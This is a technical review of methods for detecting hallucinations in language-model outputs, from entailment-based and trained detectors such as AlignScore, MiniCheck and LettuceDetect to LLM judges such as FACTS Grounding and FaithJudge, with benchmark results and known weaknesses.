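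Maynez and colleagues found question-answering checks close to useless, but later versions improved. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 72% for QuestEval on five sets of human-labeled summaries. QAFactEval, a later question-answering system, reached 83%, the same as the entailment-style detector AlignScore. But QAFactEval runs several models in sequence. On the test set in *MiniCheck*, it cost about nine times as much to run as AlignScore and was less accurate.

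Entailment models take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and return the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. FactCC (2020) trained a classifier of this type on sentences that a program had altered, for example by swapping a name or a number. SummaC (2022) used an existing entailment model to compare every source sentence with every summary sentence. Its basic version keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and averages these scores.

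### Why sentence-pair models fail on documents

Most entailment models were trained on short pairs of texts. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, cite average premise lengths of 16 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) in the common training sets. The documents in their two benchmarks averaged 439 and 2,566 tokens. When they split each document into the largest parts the model could take and averaged the scores, most faithful sentences scored close to zero. The averaging probably made this worse, since a fact stated in only one part of a document scores low against all the others.

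Comparing single sentences, as SummaC does, fails when a summary sentence combines material from more than one source sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 18–48% of summary sentences do this, depending on the dataset. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences are more than five sentences apart.

In one of their examples, a summary sentence says that Lufthansa has launched a fresh legal challenge against a pilots' strike, which could lead to the cancellation of more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights. The source sentence about the court case scores 7.81 when the hypothesis is only the legal challenge, but 0.37 when it is the whole summary sentence (the scale is arbitrary). A fully supported sentence that combines two facts could get a low score in the same way.

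### Scoring chunks and combining the scores

AlignScore (2023) compares each output sentence with a longer piece of the source. It splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. A model then estimates the probability a(cᵢ, sⱼ) that chunk cᵢ supports sentence sⱼ. For an output of n sentences, the score is

AlignScore = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ a(cᵢ, sⱼ)

Here is a made-up example with a three-chunk article and a two-sentence summary:

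| Summary sentence | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson is stepping down next year | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Zac Goldsmith won the primary after a recount | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The average of the two maxima is 0.65, so the summary would pass at a threshold of 0.5 despite the invented recount. In a longer summary, a single error would lower the average even less. Applying the strictest-label rule means taking the lowest sentence score instead, which is 0.34 here.

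Taking the maximum over chunks makes sense when one passage contains all the evidence. If half the evidence is in chunk 1 and half in chunk 3, neither chunk alone supports the sentence and the maximum stays low. A longer source also gives the detector more chances to pass an unsupported sentence by mistake. Suppose each irrelevant chunk has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring high, independently of the others. An unsupported sentence would then pass about 3% of the time with three chunks and 95% with 300.

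Averaging the k highest chunk scores reduces the effect of a single mistaken score. But if a book states a fact only once, and that chunk scores 0.95 while all the others score 0.05, averaging the top five gives 0.23. Metropolitansky and Larson tried every k from 1 to 15 for AlignScore and got the best macro F1 on both their datasets with k = 1, which is the maximum chunk score.

Larger chunks avoid some of the problem, provided the model can handle them. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, ran AlignScore and MiniCheck on RAGTruth chunk by chunk and with the full context. Checking by chunk did no better than simply measuring how much a sentence's likelihood drops when the source is removed, which requires no training. A fact-checking model given the full context did better.

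AlignScore's developers trained it on 4.7 million examples adapted from seven language tasks, but some of the examples were poor. For the question-answering data, they used a model to generate answers that were meant to be wrong, but many of these matched the right answer. Wang and colleagues cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it and trained a better detector. On their overall score, AlignScore got 83.2, the same type of base model trained on the cleaned data got 84.1, and their final detector got 86.4. Most of the gain therefore came from changes other than the cleaning, including a different base model.

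They also found that AlignScore could miss small changes in names and that minor formatting changes could greatly alter its scores. It gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze". A claim that the Blue Ridge Mountains are typically "2,000 ft" high scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02.

### Adding evidence one sentence at a time

INFUSE, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, builds a separate premise for each summary sentence:

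1. Score every source sentence against the summary sentence in both directions, and add the two entailment scores. The reverse direction helps find source sentences that support only part of the summary sentence.
2. Rank the source sentences by this total.
3. Add them to the premise one at a time, starting from the top, and run the entailment model after each addition.
4. Stop when the neutral probability stops falling, and use the entailment score from just before that point.

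The neutral probability should fall while the evidence is pushing the model toward either entailment or contradiction. For the claim "Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate, took 70% of the vote", the process might look like this (again with made-up numbers):

| Sentence added | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| "Zac Goldsmith MP will be the Conservative candidate…" | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| "He took 70% of the 9,227 votes…" | 0.10 | 0.87 |
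| "Boris Johnson, the current mayor, steps down…" | 0.16 | 0.80 |

INFUSE would stop after the third sentence and return 0.87. It would use two source sentences for this claim but might use one or six for others.

Across seven groups of human-labeled summaries, INFUSE had an average AUROC of 65.8%, compared with 63.8% for the basic version of SummaC, 62.6% for a method that retrieves a fixed number of sentences and 58.7% for the whole-document approach. The improvement is small, and INFUSE can stop too early. If an unhelpful sentence ranks above a necessary one, the neutral probability may rise, causing INFUSE to stop before it reaches the evidence. On the book-length sources in Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, it wrongly flagged most of the supported claims.

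### Training on errors that need several facts

MiniCheck (2024) changed the training data instead, generating examples that require a checker to combine passages, since ordinary entailment datasets contain few of them. In one of its examples, an interviewer notes that airlines blame weather and labor problems for delays, and an expert accepts weather as an excuse but not labor. A summary says that airlines consider both beyond their control, "but experts disagree". To find the error, a checker has to combine the two passages and notice that the expert disagreed about only one of the causes.

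They used two methods. One starts from a claim that a person wrote and invents documents to go with it. Take the claim "Goldsmith won the primary and will run for mayor":

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the primary, these might be "Goldsmith received about 6,500 votes" and "None of his rivals received more than 1,500".
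3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences, such as the one about the rivals. If a separate check finds that the fact no longer follows, the developers label this pair as unsupported.
5. They also pair each document with shorter claims built from some of the facts. The version without the rivals still supports "Goldsmith will run for mayor".

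The resulting documents can look very similar and have different labels, so a model can't do well by matching keywords.

The other method starts from real documents, which makes the training texts more natural. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The developers then delete the document's sentences one by one and recheck which facts still follow. They also test each summary sentence against the other two thirds, which may support it indirectly.

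Together the two methods produced 14,000 examples, to which the developers added 21,000 difficult pairs from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. The best of the three models they trained, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten human-labeled datasets, it reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. MiniCheck-FT5's base model reached 61.4% when trained only on ANLI, so the synthetic data seems to have mattered a great deal. MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4 both scored only about 59% on answers to questions from experts. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4. This comparison dates from April 2024, and both models are now far from the best available.

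Bespoke-MiniCheck is a later version with 7 billion parameters. It can take chunks of about 32,000 tokens, so most articles fit in one. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that it is a fine-tuned InternLM 2.5 and that Llama 3.1 405B generated its synthetic training data, although its full name begins with "Llama-3.1" and *RAGognizer* (2026) lists Llama 3 as its base model.

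Vectara's HHEM, the detector it uses for its hallucination leaderboard, also gives a single consistency score. The public version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters. Vectara says it trained the model on RAGTruth's training set and other data, but keeps the details confidential. This makes it hard to know whether other test sets resemble its training data. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that, on whole summaries from four human-labeled datasets, the average balanced accuracy was 65.8% for HHEM-2.1-Open and 73.5% for Bespoke-MiniCheck.

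### Marking the unsupported words

Token classifiers classify each output token separately. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025), which was trained on RAGTruth, takes the source, question and answer together as input, up to 4,096 tokens. It predicts the probability that each answer token is unsupported and joins neighboring tokens above 0.5 into a span. In the Goldsmith summary, it would ideally highlight only "after a recount" in the sentence containing that phrase.

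On RAGTruth's test set, the larger version of LettuceDetect, with 396 million parameters, had an F1 of 79.2% at detecting responses that contain hallucinations. A prompted GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.4%, mostly because it flagged too many responses, with a recall of 98% but a precision of 47%. LettuceDetect's F1 was 88.5% on text written from structured data, 70.2% on question answering and 59.7% on summaries.

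LettuceDetect had more trouble locating the hallucinated words, and its F1 for overlap with the annotators' spans was 58.9%. This score may reflect flaws in the labels as much as in the detector. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth examples increased the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. The increase probably reflects a stricter standard or finer splitting of spans, as well as errors missed the first time. Some of LettuceDetect's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct, and it may have learned from its training labels to ignore real errors.

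Later versions of LettuceDetect cover more languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) describes support for seven languages and adds Danish and Icelandic, using synthetic hallucinations as training data. A second-generation model with 2 billion parameters generates its findings as text and can check code and tool output.

### The strongest small detectors of 2025 and 2026

FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that also explains its verdicts, gives the best results for checking single claims. To train it, Si, Wang and colleagues (*FaithLens*, 2025) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for existing training examples. They discarded examples with a wrong label or an explanation that didn't make the base model more confident in the right answer, then selected a varied subset of the rest. They fine-tuned the model on this subset, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct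 verdicts and explanations that enabled a Llama 3.1 8B model not trained for the task to reach the right verdict.

The table shows average macro F1 on 12 human-labeled datasets. Seo and colleagues had earlier removed ambiguous items from these datasets and corrected mistaken labels.

| Detector | Parameters | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 8B | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | not public | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | not given | 84.4% |
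| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7B | 80.7% |
| ClearCheck | 8B | 80.1% |
| FactCG | 435M | 78.2% |
| AlignScore | 355M | 75.6% |

FaithLens effectively tied with GPT-5.2. Si and colleagues conclude that FaithLens outperforms it, but the difference is equivalent to about four of the roughly 1,200 test items, and GPT-5.2 did better on several datasets, including RAGTruth. The result is still impressive for an 8B model, because its base model scored only 56.3% before training. The comparison doesn't include any models from 2026.

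Seo and colleagues' label cleaning may also have affected the ranking. People reviewed a human label only if at least one of four large language models disagreed with it, so wrong labels that all four models agreed with went uncorrected. Bespoke-MiniCheck ranked second of nine detectors before the cleaning and fifth afterward. Some of that drop must be a real correction, but the procedure may also favor detectors that make the same mistakes as those four models.

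The best recent evidence for whole responses comes from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026). Its detector runs the source, the question and the finished response through a separate language model, the "observer", which generates nothing. The method averages the activations in one of the observer's middle layers over the response tokens, and a logistic regression turns the average into a probability. Because the observer didn't write the response, this works even if the generator is a closed model. Asking the same observer whether the response was supported gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than this method.

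They tested it on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. Flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.517.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 0.663 | 0.577 | measured on an older GPU |
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| LettuceDetect v2, 2B | not reported | 0.818 | not reported |
| Probe, 3B observer | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe, 14B observer | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
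| 14B probe and LettuceDetect, large | 0.924 | 0.820 | at least 198 ms |

Combining the two detectors works well, presumably because they make different mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the best combination on the test set, but they estimate that this inflated AUROC by only about 0.002 and F1 by 0.007. MiniCheck scores low partly because its developers trained it on single claims, while the other detectors in the table learned from RAGTruth's own training responses. None of these F1 scores beats the 83.9% that Kovács and Recski list for RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B from 2024.

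### Cost, speed and probabilities

Low cost is the main reason to choose a trained detector. Si and colleagues spent about $0.10 to check their 1,200 items with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. LettuceDetect can check a response before the user sees it, with no noticeable delay. A large judge model may not be an option for someone who has to check millions of outputs or keep documents on their own machines.

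These detectors also return a score without sampling several verdicts, so a user can rank outputs and send the most suspicious ones to a person. The scores vary in how well they work as probabilities. *MiniCheck* notes that most fact-checkers give scores near 0 or 1, which reveal little about how doubtful a case is. The probe's scores were more informative. On all the RAGTruth test responses, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual hallucination rates by 7 to 9 percentage points on average.

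Such probabilities hold only near the base rate at which they were measured. If the base rate changes from π to π′ and nothing else changes, the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

About 35% of the RAGTruth test responses contain a hallucination. For a generator that hallucinates in only 10% of its responses, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 17% probability of hallucination, and a response needs a score of about 0.83 before it is more likely than not to contain one. When Rathmayr and colleagues left the threshold at 0.5, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40 on the two generators with hallucination rates near 10%.

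### Where these detectors fail

Claims that depend on several pieces of evidence remain difficult to check even when everything fits in the input. Seo and colleagues found that Bespoke-MiniCheck scored well below the best prompted model on datasets that require several steps of reasoning. They trained ClearCheck on synthetic examples of such reasoning, and in Si and colleagues' tests it scored 80.3% on one of these datasets, compared with 74.9% for Bespoke-MiniCheck. MiniCheck is also designed for claims that a single document can support. With several documents, it checks each one separately and keeps the highest score, so it can miss support that is split across documents, just as AlignScore can miss support that is split across chunks.

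Pronouns cause errors when a detector checks sentences in isolation. Suppose a source reports that Goldsmith took 70% of the votes in an online primary, and a summary of it reads "Boris Johnson steps down next year. He took 70% of the votes in an online primary." The second sentence is false because "he" refers to Johnson. But its wording nearly matches the source, so a detector that checks it without the first sentence will probably accept it. Zhang and colleagues found that INFUSE and the other entailment methods they examined gave fairly high scores to sentences with this kind of error, though the study had few examples.

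The obvious remedy is to replace pronouns with names before checking. *MiniCheck* tested this using GPT-4, which changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in the datasets where context mattered, but MiniCheck-FT5's average accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Pronoun errors may be rare in those datasets rather than harmless. An extractor such as Claimify already adds the missing context to each claim, so the problem is more serious for people who only split the output into sentences.

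Unfaithful sentences that closely copy the source can also fool these detectors. Zhang and colleagues examined unfaithful sentences that INFUSE had scored near 1 and found that most differed from a source sentence only by a few words or by word order. Recent models may often make errors like these.

It is unclear how well these detectors work on generators they haven't seen. LettuceDetect's training and test responses came from the same six models, all from 2023. Rathmayr and colleagues left one generator at a time out of the probe's training data and found that this lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. That is encouraging, but the omitted model was always of the same generation as the others.

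Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that larger changes matter more. INFUSE had an AUROC of 80% on summaries of long government reports by two older models, but only about 53% on news and meeting summaries, some of them by GPT-3.5. The news and meeting sources were shorter, so length can't explain the drop. The subject matter and labeling rules also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the generators alone. Before using a trained detector on a new model, people should label a few hundred of that model's outputs and use the labels to check both recalls and reset the threshold.

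## Detection with a language model as judge

A general-purpose language model can replace a trained detector if it is prompted to look for hallucinations. This kind of judge needs no training data, can read long sources, and usually gives reasons that a person can check. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues found that even a basic judge was competitive with more elaborate detectors. The main drawbacks are cost and sensitivity to the prompt, since a small change in wording can greatly change how many errors the judge catches.

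### One judge call

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, is a convenient example because Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, printed the judge prompts in full. One template is called "JSON", after the data format of the answer. It contains:

1. Instructions to split the response into sentences and label each one supported, unsupported, contradictory, or in no need of support (a greeting, for example).
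2. A warning to be strict and to avoid world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial".
3. A short worked example about apples and bananas.
4. The user's request, the source and the response.

The judge returns a label and a short rationale for each sentence, and quotes the source for any sentence it calls supported or contradictory. For a summary of the Goldsmith passage, a good answer would look like this:

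| Sentence | Label | Rationale | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris Johnson is stepping down as mayor of London next year. | Supported | The passage states this | "Boris Johnson, the current mayor, steps down next year." |
| Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative primary with 70% of the vote after a recount. | Unsupported | The passage mentions no recount | None |

The strictest-label rule then turns these labels into a verdict on the response, which fails because of the second sentence.

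This template asks for the label before the rationale and the excerpt. Models write from left to right, so a judge that doesn't reason before it starts its answer can only use the rationale to justify a label it has already written. Many recent models do reason first. Asking for the excerpt before the label would let the evidence influence the label.

A simple text search can confirm that the quoted excerpts are in the source, but someone still has to decide whether they support the sentence.

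### Whole responses or lists of claims

Some judges give one verdict on a whole response. Ragas, a framework for evaluating RAG systems, instead has a model extract claims from the answer and check each one against the retrieved passages. *QuIM-RAG* (2025), which describes Ragas as one of its evaluation tools, gives the faithfulness score as

faithfulness = verified claims / all claims

This is FActScore's formula with the retrieved passages as the source. The summary above has three supported claims out of four, so it would score 0.75.

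*Ragas* (2023) reports that these scores agree closely with human judgments on WikiEval, a dataset built to test the framework, but WikiEval is an easy test. According to *RAG-Zeval* (2025), ChatGPT answered questions about 50 Wikipedia pages twice, once with the page and once without, and two annotators picked the more faithful answer of each pair. The annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time. A detector can do well on this test by recognizing which answer ChatGPT wrote from memory, and still miss a single wrong detail in an otherwise faithful answer.

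*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* includes a harder comparison on summaries from four human-labeled datasets. The table shows average balanced accuracy for the Ragas prompt, the FACTS template above and an older prompt for step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary.

| Judge | Claim list (Ragas) | Sentence labels (FACTS) | Whole summary, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
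| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

Claim lists helped the weakest judge a lot but lowered the strongest judges' scores by a few points. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern for splitting in general. The losses probably come from false alarms, since every extra claim is another chance to raise one. On RAGTruth summaries, moving GPT-4o from the FACTS template to claim lists lowered its balanced accuracy by 7 points and its macro F1, which false alarms reduce more here, by 13.

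### A panel of judges

FACTS Grounding ranks generators on 1,719 prompts. Each prompt includes a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge every response. Each judge's score for a generator is the share of its responses the judge accepts, and the generator's final score is the average of the three.

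A vague response can easily be faithful, so the judges also check whether the response does what the user asked. In one example, the user asks for the pros and cons of wind energy, and the response says that it is renewable and clean but has "some challenges too". A response counts as inaccurate if all three judges find that it doesn't do what the user asked. Applying this rule lowered scores by 1 to 5%.

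Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompt templates with each judge on a private set of human-labeled responses and kept the one with the highest macro F1. The table shows five of the results for GPT-4o. The counts come from the published error rates, which fit 62 unsupported and 344 supported responses. Their total, 406, is slightly more than the 402 given in the paper.

| Template | Unsupported responses caught (of 62) | Supported responses flagged (of 344) | Macro F1 |
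|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, after reasoning | 4 | 4 | 51.5% |
| Sentence by sentence, then one verdict | 8 | 11 | 55.4% |
| A separate question for each span | 22 | 35 | 63.1% |
| JSON | 42 | 59 | 69.7% |
| JSON with a second check | 51 | 135 | 57.6% |

In the second check, the judge was given only a sentence and its excerpt, and had to decide whether the excerpt supported the sentence. This check caught nine more bad responses but added 76 false alarms, perhaps because a short excerpt often leaves out who "he" is or what "the scheme" is.

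Gemini 1.5 Pro also did best with JSON. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with the second template in the table (70.2%) than with JSON (56.0%), so a prompt that suits one judge can be a poor choice for another.

Choosing templates by balanced accuracy would have led to different ones for Claude and Gemini. Asking Claude about each span separately would have caught 49 of the 62 unsupported responses instead of 34, but with 38 more false alarms. This is probably better for ranking generators. With the templates Jacovi and colleagues chose, the judges caught 55% of unsupported responses on average and accepted 89% of supported ones. By the formula for Youden's J, a true difference of ten points between two generators would then appear as a little over four points.

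*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes version 2 of the benchmark, which keeps the same documents and requests but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 human-rated responses, their macro F1 scores were 65.3% and 65.2%. The old judges had scored roughly 70% on an earlier set, but two of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored only 57% and 60% on these 320 responses with the version 1 prompt. Part of that drop may be because the earlier scores were the best of seven attempts, reported on the same responses used to choose the template. This seems unlikely to explain a full 10 to 15 points, so the newer set is probably harder.

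### FaithJudge

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which gives the judge other, human-annotated outputs for the same source. To check a new summary of an article, the judge reads the article, other models' summaries of it, and the annotators' notes on each summary. The notes mark the hallucinated spans, point to the relevant source text, and give FaithBench's labels of unwanted, benign or questionable.

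Suppose annotators had already marked "after a recount" as unsupported in another model's summary of the Goldsmith passage. A judge given that label could use it to flag "a second count of the votes" in a new summary. If the annotators had also marked "2016" as benign in a third summary, the judge would have an example of how they treat details that are true but not in the passage.

FaithBench has 75 articles, each summarized by ten models, which makes a leave-one-out test possible. For each summary, the researchers withhold its annotations, show the judge the other nine summaries of the same article with theirs, and compare the judge's verdict with the human label. The table compares the balanced accuracy of FaithJudge with the same model's best zero-shot result on FaithBench.

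| Judge | Best zero-shot prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The 84.0% covers only the 599 summaries labeled unwanted or consistent. Of these, o3-mini caught 322 of the 396 with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It flagged only 34 of the 84 benign summaries, though a strict standard would count all 84 as hallucinated. In a separate comparison that counted benign and questionable summaries as hallucinated, FaithJudge reached 77.6%, while the same judge with the FACTS template reached 65.2%. The gains on RAGTruth ranged from 4 points for question answering to 10 for text written from structured data.

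The annotated examples may help in two ways. They show what the annotators count as a hallucination, and they point out specific parts of the article that several models may get wrong. The second is probably more important, since Chen and colleagues' few-shot judge, whose examples were not chosen to match the source, did no better than their zero-shot judge. Giving FaithJudge nine annotated summaries of other articles would test this more directly.

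FaithJudge also ranks generators better than Vectara's older leaderboard does. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from a human ranking that counts every type of hallucination, and the older leaderboard ordered 16 differently.

This method only works if someone has first annotated several outputs for the same source. That is reasonable for a benchmark, where new models keep summarizing the same articles, but not for checking summaries of whatever documents users upload. A company whose chatbot answers from a few dozen policy documents could annotate some answers about each document.

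The 84% also may not hold for newer generators. In the leave-one-out test, the hidden summary always came from a model of about the same generation as the other nine. If newer models make different mistakes, the old annotations will be less helpful.

### Locating the errors

Correcting a response requires knowing what is wrong with it. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, tested whether judges can list the errors in a summary. Their benchmark has 1,405 summaries, 1,121 of them with errors. Each error has a description in plain language, such as "the summary refers to Amazon, but the text says it was Philips". Describing errors this way avoids having to decide which words to mark.

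Researchers started from an existing dataset whose annotators had explained what was wrong with each summary, and found that the annotations missed many errors. A language model suggested further candidates and the researchers reviewed them, which raised the total from 1,627 errors to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original dataset labeled consistent, 128 contained errors. The expanded dataset is a better test, but it may somewhat favor judges that detect the same kinds of errors as the model that suggested the candidates.

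GPT-4o matched each judge's list of errors with the human list, and people who checked the matches found that it had about 95% precision and 92% recall. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. The table gives the average F1 of four models from 2024: Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Method | Average F1 |
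|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.46 |
| One prompt with examples | 0.54 |
| One prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.60 |
| Split into facts, check each, merge duplicates | 0.55 |
| Ask whether there is any error, then list errors if yes | 0.54 |

The last method fails because judges are too cautious in the first step and pass many summaries that contain errors. Asking for a list of errors and treating a non-empty list as a yes gave a higher F1 than asking the yes/no question directly. Asking for the list is therefore better even when only a yes or no is needed.

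*PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores four steps of the judging process separately: splitting the text into claims, finding evidence, evaluating the evidence, and locating the hallucination. Its 12,000 test cases come from summarization, question answering and style transfer. Current models had the most trouble finding evidence, and fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data improved this step substantially.

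PROBE also found that all models did considerably better working through several steps than with a single prompt. This seems to conflict with the poor result for splitting in the table above. The difference may be that PROBE has a separate step for finding evidence, while splitting a summary into facts doesn't help the judge find the right passage. Retrieving the relevant passages before judging may help with long sources.

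### Accepting what is true

Judges often accept a true statement that the source doesn't contain, because it matches what they learned in training. This was the most common reason for missed errors in all four models that Peisakhovsky and colleagues studied. To check that the models' prior knowledge was responsible, the researchers replaced true additions that the judges had missed with false ones of the same kind, such as another British city in place of London. The source supported neither version, but judges caught 88.1% of the false ones. They might have caught some of the original errors on a second attempt, but surely not that many.

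Adding a special label for such content doesn't solve the problem. In a version of FaithJudge with three labels, o3-mini labeled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries "benign" and 51 "consistent", even though it had seen the annotators use the "benign" label. Requiring an excerpt for every "supported" verdict is more promising, because a judge that relies on memory has nothing relevant to quote. Anyone with labeled errors can repeat the replacement test on their own judge. If the judge catches far more of the false versions than the true ones, its "supported" verdicts on names, dates and places need rechecking.

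The bias also appears in a milder form with models from 2026. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine models turn small sets of facts into sentences. Some inputs were true, and the researchers made others false by swapping in the wrong names or dates. A faithful output repeats the input even when it is false. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Kimi K3 judge scored outputs 0.35 points higher than people did when the input was true, and 0.16 points higher when it was false.

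That difference of 0.19 is small, but the study was designed to test whether generators are less faithful to false inputs, and that effect was also small. It was only 0.05 by Kimi's scores and 0.18 by those of another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the judge's bias could account for all of it. It is less clear that the judge's beliefs cause the bias. The judges couldn't reliably tell which inputs were false, and they didn't penalize sentences they thought were false any more than people did.

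### Skipped parts and imagined omissions

A judge can miss an unsupported claim when the rest of the sentence is supported. For example, it may confirm that Goldsmith won the primary with 70% of the vote but overlook the unsupported mention of a recount at the end of the same sentence. Few studies seem to have measured directly how often this happens, but some results suggest it is common. GPT-4o caught 4 of 62 unsupported responses when it gave one verdict on the whole response and 42 when it had to label every sentence. Judges also found more of the faulty summaries when they had to list errors. However, the longer instructions may simply have made the judges more likely to flag any text, which would also explain why false alarms increased.

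The usual remedy is to make the judge go through the parts of a claim before giving a verdict. *CLATTER* (2025) prompts the judge to decompose the claim first. As in VeriTrail, the parts stay in one prompt, so the judge can still take into account how they relate.

Judges also raise false alarms, such as flagging a summary for leaving something out. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told their judges to check only what the summary contained, but the two most common kinds of false alarm were still flagging omissions and failing to see that a fact follows from the source. Asking the judge to quote the unsupported words from the output should prevent most false alarms about omissions, since an omission has no words to quote.

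### Sensitivity to the prompt

Newer models are still sensitive to the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the judge prompt in version 2 of FACTS Grounding as slightly modified. The published scores imply that GPT-5 caught 19 of 68 unsupported responses with the old prompt and 46 with the new one, but the number of supported responses it wrongly flagged also rose, from 18 to 69 out of 252. Two people using the same model to judge the same responses could therefore report very different hallucination rates if their prompts differed.

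The criterion in a judge's prompt can matter even more than the prompt's format, as Valjakka and colleagues found when GPT-5.4 applied a faithfulness prompt literally. Background information can also shift a judge's scores. When Kochelka and colleagues told the judges whether each input was true, counterfactual or fictional, DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.15 points and agreed less well with human scores, while Kimi's rose by only 0.05 points.

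A prompt chosen to fit human labels, like a threshold, has to be tested on labeled items that weren't used to choose it. Kochelka and colleagues used DeepSeek as the judge and repeatedly revised their prompt to fit 540 human-scored outputs. DeepSeek's weighted kappa with the human scores, which counts near misses on the scale as partial agreement, was 0.56 on those outputs and 0.35 on 108 new ones. A change of model is a reason to repeat the test, even if the prompt stays the same.

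### Leniency toward a model's own outputs

Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Part of such a gap can come from differences in quality between generators. Comparing the scores the three judge models gave themselves with the scores they gave each other removes these differences, because each model then counts equally often as judge and as generator. By this measure, the judges favored their own outputs by about two points.

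The same calculation for FaithJudge shows almost no tendency for judges to favor their own responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 511 responses from all three models. On average, a judge found about 68 hallucinated responses among its own and about 71 among another model's. Gemini ranked o3-mini's responses slightly above its own, while o3-mini and Llama both ranked Gemini's first.

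A judge's strictness matters much more than whether it comes from the generator's family. In the same test, Llama flagged twice as many responses as Gemini. In FACTS Grounding, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted about 89% of the responses written by the three judge models, and GPT-4o accepted 74%. Using the same judge and prompt for every generator is therefore more important than avoiding a judge from the generator's family, though it is best to do both.

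A panel of judge models also reduces favoritism, but it does not always improve accuracy. A majority vote of the three FaithJudge models had higher balanced accuracy than o3-mini alone on three of four datasets. When o3-mini was combined with the weaker Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, the vote reached 80.2% on FaithBench, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini alone.

### Results with newer judges

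Kochelka and colleagues provide some of the most recent comparisons with human faithfulness scores. The table shows each judge's weighted kappa.

| Judge | 540 outputs used for tuning | 108 new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

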